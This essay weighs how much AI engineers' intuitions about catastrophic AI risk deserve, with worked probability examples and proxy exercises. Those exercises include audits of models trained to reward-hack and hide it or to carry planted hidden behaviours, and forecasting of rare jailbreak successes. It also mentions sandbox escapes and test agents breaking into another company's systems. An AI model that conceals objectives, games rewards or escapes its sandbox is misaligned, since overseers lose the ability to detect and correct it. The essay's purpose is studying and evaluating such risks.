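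Readers can assess an explicit argument about catastrophe even if the speaker's technical intuition doesn't carry over to the subject. The forum essay *Red teaming existential risk from AI* says that a physician reads an MRI scan better than an eight-year-old does, but that we may want to give their judgments about a coming apocalypse equal weight. It recommends judging the argument instead of the speaker, which is sound advice when the premises are public. When a premise depends on how training works in practice, an engineer may still be the best person to check it.

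A dispute between LeCun and Yampolskiy shows how far that checking can go. *Why They Disagree* (2025) breaks their positions into separate premises. LeCun expects superintelligence to emerge gradually, so that engineers can improve its guardrails as they go. Yampolskiy replies that permanent safety would require the most complex software ever written to run without a bug for a hundred years or more. If each year carried a 1% chance of a fatal bug, the chance of avoiding one for a century would be 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. At 0.1% a year, it would be about 90%.

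LeCun doesn't accept that one failure would be fatal, because he thinks well-behaved AI systems could counter a rogue one. Engineers can confirm that complex software has bugs and that repeated correction removes many of them. But the disagreement is about whether people could recover from the first serious failure of a system more capable than they are, and nobody has experience with such a failure.

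### A catastrophe in three steps

An engineer may know one step on the way to a catastrophe very well and the others hardly at all. Suppose that the probability of a catastrophe by one particular route is:

P = a · b · c

- a is the probability that developers will build AI systems that can do most AI research without human help.
- b is the probability that, if they do, one of these systems will escape human control.
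- c is the probability that, if one escapes, it will cause a catastrophe before people can stop it.

An engineer's practice is most relevant to a, since she works on capabilities and sees how quickly they improve. Suppose, for illustration, that she puts a between 0.7 and 0.9. She is much less sure of the other two, and puts b between 0.01 and 0.5 and c between 0.05 and 0.8. The product then ranges from 0.7 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.00035 to 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.36. The table shows how much this range would narrow if she knew one of the three values exactly.

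| What she knows exactly | Lowest P | Highest P | Highest divided by lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.00035 | 0.36 | about 1,029 |
| a = 0.8 | 0.0004 | 0.32 | 800 |
| b = 0.1 | 0.0035 | 0.072 | about 21 |
| c = 0.2 | 0.0014 | 0.09 | about 64 |

Certainty about the step she has practised barely narrows the range of her answer, because her highest value for a is only 1.3 times her lowest, compared with 50 times for b and 16 times for c. Even limited evidence about control would help her more. If she concluded from a series of sandbox escapes that b was at least 0.05, and a was fixed at 0.8, her answer would range from 0.002 to 0.32, a factor of 160.

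Multiplying probabilities can mislead. *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021) quotes a sceptic's claim that doomsday scenarios involve "a long sequence of if-then contingencies", any of which could fail. Ten steps at 50% each give a probability of about 0.1%, but ten steps at 90% give about 35%. Each probability must also assume that the earlier steps have happened. A system able to escape human control is probably more capable than most, so someone who estimates the probability of a later step by thinking of an ordinary system will set it too low.

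A chain also covers only one route to catastrophe. *Ordinary claims require ordinary evidence*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that optimists picture a few scenarios, find them improbable and overlook the rest. If there were ten independent routes with a 1% chance each, the chance that at least one led to catastrophe would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6%. However, counting slight variations of one scenario as separate routes can overstate the risk.

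Companies use causal chains too. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer that starts from catastrophic outcomes and maps the pathways that could lead to them. It treats an outcome as plausible only if someone can identify a causal pathway to it and define a threat scenario that people can simulate. This gives engineers something to test, but it gives no weight to pathways nobody has thought of. Before 2025, for example, few people would have drawn a pathway from training a model on insecure code to outputs in favor of enslaving humans.

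### Confidence without practice

An engineer who corrects models every week may feel sure that people will always be able to correct them. If asked whether people could correct a far more capable model, she may instead answer the easier question of whether she can correct her current one, which psychologists call attribute substitution. The answers could differ because a more capable model might hide its faults and talk her out of retraining it, which her current model doesn't do.

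A result from Field's survey may reflect this. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* reports that people who wanted AGI soon gave an average rating of 3.4 out of 5 to the statement that we can always turn off misbehaving AIs, while people who never wanted AGI gave it 1.8. Confidence in the off switch may make people more eager for AGI, or eagerness may make the off switch look more reliable. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations, and neither would be a sign of skill.

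The same mistake can produce alarm. An engineer who has just watched a model do a month of her work in an afternoon may be badly shaken. If someone then asks her how likely extinction is, she may base her answer on how shaken she feels.

In *Epistemic Trespassing*, Ballantyne (2019) describes the wider problem of experts who confidently judge matters in another field without the evidence or skills it requires. His best-known example is Linus Pauling, who won Nobel Prizes for chemistry and peace and later claimed that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer. Ballantyne thinks trespassing is most common with what he calls hybridized questions, which need evidence or skills from two or more fields. Explaining why the dinosaurs died out, for instance, requires palaeontology, geology and climate science.

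AI catastrophe is also a hybridized question, because the answer depends on computer security, biology and politics as well as machine learning. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) therefore applies the idea of trespassing to people who say that only the opinions of the engineers who build and test AI products matter. Andrew Critch, quoted in the Psychology of Technology Institute's *Forecasting (with) AI* (2019), similarly warns that an expert in nuclear engineering or AI isn't necessarily "an expert in reasoning about human extinction".

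Trespassers often defend themselves by saying that their skills carry over. Ballantyne tests this defence against psychological research on learning. In one experiment, boys in Cincinnati shot at an underwater target with an air gun. One group first learned how water bends light and makes the target appear out of place. When the experimenters changed the target's depth, these boys needed fewer shots to hit it than boys who had only practised. But skill often fails to carry over even when two tasks look almost identical to an outsider. Children in Brazil who did sums correctly while selling corn and peanuts in the street couldn't solve similar problems on paper at school.

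Knowledge of refraction helped the boys because the water was the same at both depths. Their adjustments could have been wrong in a liquid that bent light differently. Engineers' knowledge of loss curves has carried over to larger models, as the boys' knowledge did to a new depth. But their experience of correcting simpler models may not apply to a model capable enough to anticipate correction and work around it.

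Ballantyne adds that the best evidence that a skill has carried over to a new field is a record of good judgment there. If a classical pianist claims to play jazz, we can ask him to play. We can't test an engineer's judgment about catastrophe in a similar way, so her confidence that her skill carries over has no more support than the judgment itself.

### Who owns the question of catastrophe?

Noah Smith, who writes the blog Noahpinion, objects in *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?* that Ballantyne never explains who decides where one field ends and another begins. Experts mostly certify one another, so a group can claim a subject without understanding it, which Smith calls squatting. His example is string theorists, who in his view kept their authority for years by promising tests of the theory that never came.

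This objection is especially strong for AI catastrophe. *AI Risk Skepticism* points out that expertise in developing AI differs from expertise in AI safety. Safety researchers know more of the relevant arguments, and some study deception or loss of control directly, but none of them has a record of correctly predicting catastrophes either. The idea of trespassing shows that engineers are making judgments outside their own field, but there may be no experts in predicting AI catastrophe to whom they could defer.

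Smith also thinks outsiders bring benefits. In one study he cites, roofers, carpenters and inline skaters suggested ways to overcome workers' reluctance to wear safety gear, and each group's ideas were more novel for the other groups' fields than for its own. An AI engineer might likewise see a danger that a biologist or a diplomat has missed. But the study measured how novel the ideas were, and someone with a novel idea about catastrophe can still badly misjudge its probability.

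In *Mind the guardrails*, Levy and Varley think that trespassers, people who make judgments outside their own field, have the relevant skills more often than most philosophers have recognised. But they think trespassers usually lack the know-how, acquired through long experience in a field, to tell whose opinions to take seriously and when to be cautious in disagreeing. An engineer who reads up on biological weapons might understand every paper and still not know which claims specialists quietly disregard.

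Engineers can also contribute without trespassing. Ballantyne suggests making conditional claims and leaving another field to establish the "if" part. For example, an engineer could say that if an attacker needs a certain kind of laboratory advice, this model can provide it, and let a biologist judge whether the attacker needs it. He also recommends working with people from the other field who can test an answer. In the three-step calculation, the engineer would supply *a* and some of the evidence for *b*, while specialists in security and disease worked on *c*.

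Such qualifications may not be enough when listeners can't tell where the expertise ends. *Epistemic Trespassing and Expert Witness Testimony* (2022) argues that a courtroom witness who strays outside her field is trespassing even if she says she is no longer speaking as an expert. Similarly, if a television presenter introduces an engineer by her job at an AI company, viewers may still have that job in mind when she gives her personal probability of extinction.

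### The same discount for alarm and reassurance

In *Existential Risk?*, a 2023 letter published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, a practitioner wrote, "I struggle to see how AI could pose any meaningful risk for our extinction." The writer couldn't picture a route to disaster and felt reassured. Coxon didn't picture one either, but felt terrified. Neither feeling comes from experience with such a disaster, so both deserve very little weight.

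Suppose a listener puts the risk at 5%, and thinks an engineer would feel alarmed 60% of the time if AI were on course for catastrophe and 50% of the time if it weren't. Hearing that the engineer is alarmed should raise the listener's estimate to 5.9%, and hearing that the engineer is calm should lower it to 4.0%. If engineers' feelings had no connection with the danger, the estimate would stay at 5% in both cases. Ignoring an alarmed engineer's intuition therefore leaves the listener with whatever estimate the other evidence supports, which may be high.

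In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei sets out the dangers of powerful AI and also writes that he believes "deeply in our ability to prevail". He runs Anthropic, so his factual claims about its models deserve attention, but his fear and his faith in humanity both need support beyond his position there.

*AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies website, which warns of extinction, collects comments by prominent AI scientists and engineers. It introduces them with a 2022 survey in which 48% of 738 respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome. This shows that the worry is widespread among people who know the technology, which makes their reasons worth reading, but it can't show that they have learned to recognise an approaching catastrophe.

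Engineers' lack of authority on catastrophe doesn't give authority to outsiders, because economists, philosophers and superforecasters have never had feedback on an AI catastrophe either. The Psychology of Technology Institute reports Philip Tetlock's finding that generalists with broad knowledge tend to forecast better than specialists, but he learned this from questions whose answers eventually became known. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* notes that its experts' estimates were within a factor of ten of those on forecasting platforms, but this agreement adds little because the outside forecasts are also untested on AI catastrophe.

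Experts' concern may still provide some evidence. In a discussion of *The Basic Argument for AI Safety*, a critic wrote that there was no good reason to expect superintelligence in the near future. The philosopher Richard Chappell replied in January 2026 that superintelligence is more likely to arrive in a decade when AI has just made surprising progress and a fair number of experts think it could come soon. His argument is about when superintelligence might arrive, and engineers have better evidence on that than on whether it would kill people.

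### Who has to prove what?

If nobody's intuition can settle the question, people still have to decide what to do, and they disagree about which side must produce the evidence. In *Extraordinary Claims Require Extraordinary Evidence*, the newsletter writer daveshap puts the burden on people who predict disaster. He calls the claim that AI will probably kill everyone extraordinary and says there is very little evidence for it. *Why They Disagree* records a related complaint from the investor Marc Andreessen that arguments for existential risk lack testable hypotheses. Both objections work well against a confident prediction of extinction, but less well against the claim that the risk is too high to ignore, which may need a probability of only a few per cent.

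The case for reassurance also has gaps. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) finds that critics have mostly made their case in blog posts, opinion pieces and social media, and that hardly any scholarly work develops it rigorously. Their conclusion may still be right, but a government has little research to rely on.

Price puts a heavier burden of proof on people who dismiss the risk, because a mistaken dismissal could do far more harm than a mistaken warning. Emergency rooms similarly accept many false alarms about heart attacks to avoid missing a real one. By the same logic, if a catastrophe would do 10,000 times as much harm as a precaution that reliably prevents it, the precaution is worthwhile whenever the probability of catastrophe is above 1 in 10,000. The threshold is higher if the precaution might fail or create dangers of its own.

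This asymmetry concerns the consequences of being wrong, so we can still discount alarm and reassurance equally as evidence. A government could consider an engineer's fear and her colleague's calm equally uninformative and still take precautions.

Price considers the objection that his principle would let anyone block anything by describing a large enough disaster. He replies that the probabilities people claim for AI disaster are far from tiny, and that decision-makers will have to rely on the expertise of those who raise the concern. Both replies assume that the experts' probabilities are meaningful, which is what is in doubt. His principle better supports investigating the risk than imposing any particular restriction. Narayanan and Kapoor, who want governments to justify restrictions on people's freedom, could accept it as a reason to investigate.

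Waiting for strong evidence can also favour opponents of regulation. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) points out that calls for "evidence-based policy" helped to delay regulation of tobacco in the 1960s and fossil fuels in the 1980s. It argues that regulators should first make AI risks easier to identify and study. Researchers could count the people who had fallen ill from tobacco, but decisive evidence about a sudden AI catastrophe might not exist until it happened.

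Some writers think developers should have to prove that their models are safe. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) borrows Judge Weeramantry's argument, from his dissent in a nuclear testing case, that the party creating a threat of irreversible damage often holds most of the information about it. AI companies do know far more than outsiders about their training methods and test results, but like outsiders, they don't know how likely a catastrophe is, so they can't disclose it.

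The forum post *Shifting the burden of proof* describes the usual approach to testing as assuming that a model is safe if evaluators find no evidence of danger. A clean result is more reassuring when the tests are better. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model has some dangerous ability, and the tests never raise a false alarm. If the tests detect the ability 95% of the time, a clean result lowers the probability to 1.2%. If they detect it only 30% of the time, the probability is still 14.9%.

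*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) favours safety cases, which require developers to show in advance that a model is safe. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) quotes a definition of a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the product stays below a maximum level of risk set by the regulator. In that argument, the developer identifies hazards, models risk scenarios and evaluates its safeguards.

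*Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) calls for a mathematical proof of safety before anyone deploys a system that contains an AI agent. A program is safe in this sense only if it behaves safely on every possible input, so one counterexample disproves its safety, but no number of successful tests can prove it. No general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary program is safe, and some safe programs have no proof of safety, so developers would have to design the system with a proof in mind. Even then, the guarantee depends on conditions that the proof doesn't establish, such as the soundness of the program that checks the proof.

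Nobody currently knows how to prove that a large language model is safe in this sense, so strictly requiring proof would amount to a ban on new releases. A safety case is more achievable because it can include test results and reasoned judgment. But for a catastrophe that has never happened, the developer would have to rely on its engineers' judgment about whether people could keep control and what would happen if they lost it. The regulator would then rely on the same untested intuitions, although a written safety case would at least let outsiders see where the developer relied on them.

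## Can the missing feedback be supplied?

A regulator reading a safety case can't score a developer's engineers on catastrophes, but could ask how well they judge something related that has an outcome. A proxy outcome is an observable result that gives feedback in place of one nobody can observe. Doctors who prescribe blood pressure tablets, for example, check the patient's blood pressure instead of waiting to see who has a stroke. The table lists six exercises that might help engineers judge catastrophic risk, though the last produces no score.

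| Exercise | What people predict | When they learn the answer | What must be true for the result to bear on catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded predictions | How a model will behave after training | Days to weeks after the run | The same warning signs work in far more capable models |
| Planted-fault audits | Which fault someone has hidden in a model | Within days | Dangerous faults that arise by accident resemble planted ones |
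| Extrapolation to rare behaviour | The worst response among many more requests | Days in a test, longer after release | Rare behaviour follows the pattern of common behaviour, and leads towards catastrophe |
| Cooke's classical model | Facts that the organiser already knows | Immediately | People who judge those facts well also judge catastrophe well |
| Predicting other forecasters | What a group will say | Once the group has answered | The group is right |
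| Premortem | Nothing | Never | Someone tests the reasons it produces |

### Predictions recorded before a training run

OpenAI registered forecasts of GPT-4's programming scores before the model had finished training, and a company could also register forecasts of a model's behaviour. For example, before each fine-tuning run, an engineer could write down the probability that the finished model would rewrite a test so that a broken program passes. A colleague with no stake in the run would choose the questions and carry out the tests, so the engineer couldn't pick easy questions or reinterpret a vague answer afterwards.

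Suppose she does this for 40 runs, and the unwanted behaviour appears in 10 of them. She gave a 60% chance to 12 runs, including 8 where it appeared, and a 10% chance to the other 28. Her Brier score is (8 × 0.16 + 4 × 0.36 + 2 × 0.81 + 26 × 0.01) / 40, or 0.115. Someone who knew only the overall rate and said 25% every time would get a worse score of 0.188, so she can tell which runs are more likely to show the behaviour. A program with access to the same records might do better.

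Unlike delayed releases, small training runs also give engineers feedback on their warnings. A company can train a small model in a sandbox even if an engineer expects it to turn malicious, so she learns about her false alarms as well as her oversights. This is riskier with capable models. For example, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems from inside a test.

An engineer gets feedback only on questions that somebody asks. Predicting code quality, for example, would not have taught anyone about emergent misalignment. One remedy is to have a second team probe each model for surprises, and to ask the engineer beforehand how likely the team is to find a serious one. A good record on small runs may also not carry over to more capable models, where effects like emergent misalignment can be stronger.

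### Searching for a planted fault

*Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) tested whether investigators can find a fault deliberately put into a model. One group trained a model to pursue reward hacking and to conceal this. Four other teams, who didn't know what the fault was, then investigated the model. Three of them found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart et al., 2026). The fourth could only converse with the model, while the others could also examine its parameters and training data. With four teams, the 95% interval for the success rate runs from about 19% to 99%.

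An audit gives clear feedback within days, but a team that has learned the answer can't search the same model again. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore built 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations or subtly favouring Russia's interests. They planted each behaviour in two ways and used two kinds of training to stop the models from disclosing it. An AI agent replaced the human investigators and succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right.

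The agent succeeded in 35.5% of attempts when it could only converse with the model, and in 58.0% with the best extra tool. How the researchers trained the model also made a large difference. Across all the tools, the agent found 51.3% of the faults in the easiest group of models and 22.2% in the hardest. An engineer who practised only on the easy group would overrate her methods. The researchers warn of "building false confidence in tools that fail on harder targets".

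Suggestions could also mislead the agent. One tool gave it summaries of earlier test conversations, many of them about sabotage. In runs where the agent read these, it questioned the model about a third as often, and in half of those runs it used its questions to check ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation. It found the model's hidden concern for animal welfare in 37 of 64 attempts with this tool available, and in 60 of 64 without it. An engineer who has read a lot about AI sabotage may be similarly slow to notice a different kind of danger, though people may be harder to distract.

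Every model in this collection has a planted fault, so the audits don't penalise false alarms. Suppose an engineer practises on a mixture of half faulty and half clean models, finds 90% of the faults, and wrongly suspects 10% of the clean models. Her suspicions are then right 90% of the time. If only 1% of her company's real models have such a fault, her suspicions would be right about 8% of the time with the same skill. Nobody knows how common such faults are, so she can't allow for this.

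Planted faults may also be easier to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow fine-tuning changes a small part of a model's internal workings, while a fault that emerges from ordinary training may be more spread out. Even an engineer who found every fault would have had no practice judging how much harm each could do.

### Forecasting rare behaviour from common behaviour

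After release, a model may answer billions of requests. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, forecast the worst responses from a much smaller sample. A prompt that a model nearly always refuses may still work occasionally, so it has some probability p of producing a harmful response even if none appears in the test. They estimate p for each prompt and convert it into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p. They then fit a straight line to the ten highest scores:

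log S(ψ) = aψ + b

S(ψ) is the fraction of prompts that score above ψ, and a and b are constants. Extending the line gives the score that only one prompt in 10,000 or 100,000 should exceed.

If the line gives a p of 10⁻⁶ for the worst prompt in 100 and 10⁻⁴ for the worst in 1,000, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies the exponent by the same factor, here 4/6. The worst prompt in 10,000 should have a p of 10^(−2.67), or about 0.2%, and the worst in 100,000 should have 10^(−1.78), or about 1.7%.

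Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the probability for the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sample sizes they tried, 72% were that close, and about a third were too low. In most of these tests, they measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which is only a proxy for useful instructions.

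The forecast depends on two assumptions, which Schwarzer and Niekum set out in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026). The line must stay straight beyond the test data, and the test must include the kinds of prompt that cause the worst responses. They checked the method on real user prompts labelled "toxic", forecasting how likely a model was to begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, by a factor of about 60 in one example they chose because the error was large.

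If a model's responses to common prompts reveal little about its responses to rare ones, no forecaster who sees only the common prompts can predict the rare responses well. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore propose training the model further to make its rare failures easier to extrapolate. In two artificial settings, this reduced the squared forecast error by factors of 14 and 60. Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, instead blend a model with a less safe version of itself and use the blend to estimate how often the original misbehaves.

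These are calculations, but an engineer could use them to train her intuition. She could write down her forecast before the larger test and learn within days whether hers or the formula's was closer. But she would be practising on single responses from one model. A catastrophe might require a long series of actions by a different model, along with people who failed to stop it.

### Cooke's classical model

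When an organisation asks a panel of experts about a risk, it has to decide how much each answer should count. In 1991, Roger Cooke proposed weighting experts by how well they answer questions whose answers the organiser already knows. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, describes the procedure:

1. Each expert answers a set of these "seed" questions, typically about ten. For each one she gives a low, a middle and a high value, and should think there is a 5%, 50% and 95% chance, respectively, that the truth lies below them.
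2. The three values divide the possible answers into four bins, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers. The organiser compares these shares (pₖ) with the shares that really fall into each bin (sₖ), using T = 2N · Σ sₖ log(sₖ/pₖ), where N is the number of questions. The calibration score C is the approximate probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a T at least this large by chance.
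3. The information score I rewards narrow ranges. For each question it is Σ pₖ log(pₖ/rₖ), where rₖ is the share of the panel's overall range that bin k takes up, and the organiser averages it over the questions.
4. An expert's weight is proportional to C × I, or zero if C is below a cut-off. The organiser uses these weights to average the experts' probabilities on the questions of real interest.

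Suppose Anna and Ben each answer ten seed questions. The true answers fall into Anna's four bins 0, 5, 4 and 1 times, and into Ben's 2, 3, 3 and 2 times. Ben's 90% ranges therefore miss the truth four times, when they should miss it about once. T is 1.50 for Anna and 6.22 for Ben, which gives calibration scores of 0.68 and 0.10.

Ben's answers are more precise, since his 90% ranges cover a fifth of the overall range and Anna's cover half. If the two middle bins are equally wide, and so are the two outer ones, his information score is 1.15 and hers is 0.37. Multiplying each person's two scores gives 0.25 for Anna and 0.12 for Ben. If the rest of the panel falls below the cut-off, Anna gets about 68% of the weight and Ben gets 32%. If Anna then puts the chance of some AI-assisted attack at 10% and Ben puts it at 50%, the panel's weighted average is about 23%, compared with 30% for a simple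 average of their two answers.

Most experts do badly on the seed questions. Calleo reanalysed 45 studies with 453 experts and found that 75% of the experts had a calibration score below 0.05. To test whether the weights help on new questions, researchers hide some seed questions, calculate weights from the rest, and score the panel on the hidden ones. Robert Clemen did this in 2008 and found no clear advantage over a simple average. Abigail Colson and Cooke reported in 2017 that the weights did better in most of the 33 studies they examined.

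Calleo's simulations also gave mixed results. On new questions, weighted panels without a cut-off had prediction errors 13% to 19% smaller than those of equally weighted panels. When the cut-off was set to maximise a panel's score on the seed questions, one or two experts got nearly all the weight, and the panel did little or no better than an equally weighted one.

Seed questions about AI may provide little independent evidence, because a single surprise can affect many benchmark scores at once. Calleo estimated that the 18 to 21 seed questions in three studies of political violence, conflict and economics provided only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones.

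Clear examples of Cooke's weights in AI risk work from 2025 or 2026 are hard to find. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) describes performance weighting as a standard method in high-stakes fields, and lists studies that use expert judgment to turn AI benchmark scores into risk estimates. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), experts scored well if they gave wider ranges where they departed from the consensus. The study distinguishes this from calibration against the truth. The review of their answers found some apparent carelessness. One expert gave an estimate three times lower than the stated baseline, and another gave the same answer for every task, regardless of difficulty.

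For loss of control, an organiser would also struggle to find suitable seed questions, because there are no historical analogues, as *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026) notes. Questions about benchmarks would work as substitutes only if people who answer them well also judge catastrophe well. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on short-range questions had almost no correlation with estimates of long-term risk. Weighting people by accuracy might therefore barely change a large panel's answer, unless most of the weight went to one or two people who happened to hold extreme views.

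### Rewarding people for predicting one another

That tournament also rewarded participants for predicting each other's forecasts, as Clancy (2024) explains in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*. Forecasting researchers call this reciprocal scoring. Organisers had to wait until 2024 and 2030 to award prizes for accuracy on questions about those dates, but they can score predictions of other participants' answers as soon as they have collected the answers. If participants expect each other to reason carefully from the evidence, the best way to predict the others' answers is to do the same.

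The method breaks down when people expect the group to be wrong. Suppose an engineer knows that her colleagues will say the risk is 10%. Whether the best available evidence supports 1% or 40%, she wins by predicting 10% and would lose by assuming that they agree with her. Her score therefore measures how well she understands her colleagues' opinions, not how well she understands the risk. This is useful for finding out whether two sides of a dispute understand each other.

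Clancy calls the tournament's forecasts of biological catastrophe "the gold standard", partly because participants had incentives to be accurate, but accepts that the forecasts may be wrong. For events many decades away, though, participants could be rewarded quickly only for predicting what other people would say.

### Imagining that the disaster has happened

Gary Klein, who studied the fireground commanders, also devised the premortem, an exercise for teams about to begin a project. Everyone imagines that the project has failed badly and writes down the reasons before anyone speaks. This lets people raise doubts without seeming disloyal to the plan.

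Before a release, engineers might imagine that it's 2030 and the new model has caused mass death, then write down how it happened. One might write that nobody was reading the monitoring logs, and another that a customer had connected the model to laboratory equipment. The team can investigate these explanations, but they can't learn from the exercise which ones are right, so it gives them no feedback, however often they repeat it.

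A premortem can also distort judgment. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) warns that experts may give too much weight to a recent, well-known failure, so after July 2026 many teams would probably list a sandbox escape first. To balance the vivid stories of disaster, a team could also imagine that it's 2100 and no catastrophe has occurred, then explain why.

Engineers can turn some of the reasons behind their intuitions into recorded predictions. If an engineer suspects that nobody reads the logs, she could record a prediction about whether anyone will report a suspicious entry within a week, and a colleague could then plant one. The result would give her some evidence about her company's monitoring.

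### When practice on a proxy helps

In the 1980s, doctors gave drugs for irregular heartbeats to people who had survived heart attacks, because survivors with irregular heartbeats died more often. The drugs made heartbeats more regular, and heart traces gave doctors quick, clear feedback that the treatment was working. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial then found that patients taking two of these drugs died at more than twice the rate of patients taking a placebo. Irregular heartbeats had been a good warning sign, but the drugs also affected survival in ways the heart traces didn't show.

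Researchers discovered the mistake in the trial by counting deaths, but nobody can do the equivalent for AI catastrophe. Suppose an engineer's judgments correlate with the proxy at r, and the proxy correlates with the real outcome at ρ. If she knows about the real outcome only through the proxy, her judgments correlate with the real outcome at r × ρ. With r = 0.7 and ρ = 0.2, that is 0.14. Practice can raise r, and a company can measure it, but measuring ρ would require many cases in which researchers had observed both the proxy and the real outcome.

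Anyone defending a proxy therefore has to argue that it shares causes with the catastrophe. If the danger is that training rewards a model for getting around its monitors, audits of models that have learned to hide a fault share part of that cause, so skill at such audits might carry over. Practice at these audits is nearly irrelevant if the danger is that competing companies hand control to AI systems too quickly. An engineer who cites her record on a proxy should say which route to catastrophe she has in mind.

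Existing tests often leave out important causes. Jackson and colleagues, reporting on a workshop with 22 experts, say that most evaluations use controlled and simplified conditions, while risk models need to cover attackers who adapt and long interactions between people and AI systems. Organisations then ask experts to fill the gap. But the report says that experts struggle to give informed judgments without data to calibrate on, so their answers can't fully make up for weak tests.

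A company can check whether engineers who judge one proxy well also judge others well. It could score engineers on this year's models and see whether the same people do best on next year's, or whether those who find planted faults also foresee accidental ones. If the skill doesn't carry over from one generation of models to the next, it's unlikely to extend to catastrophe. If it does, the company has more reason to listen to those engineers, although their judgment remains untested on outcomes worse than any observed so far.

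Practice may make an engineer more confident even if the proxy is poor, because prompt and consistent feedback feels like learning. A company could check for this by asking for her range of estimates for the risk of extinction before and after a year of audits. If the range has halved, she should be able to name something she learned about extinction. Success at finding planted faults would not alone justify the narrower range.
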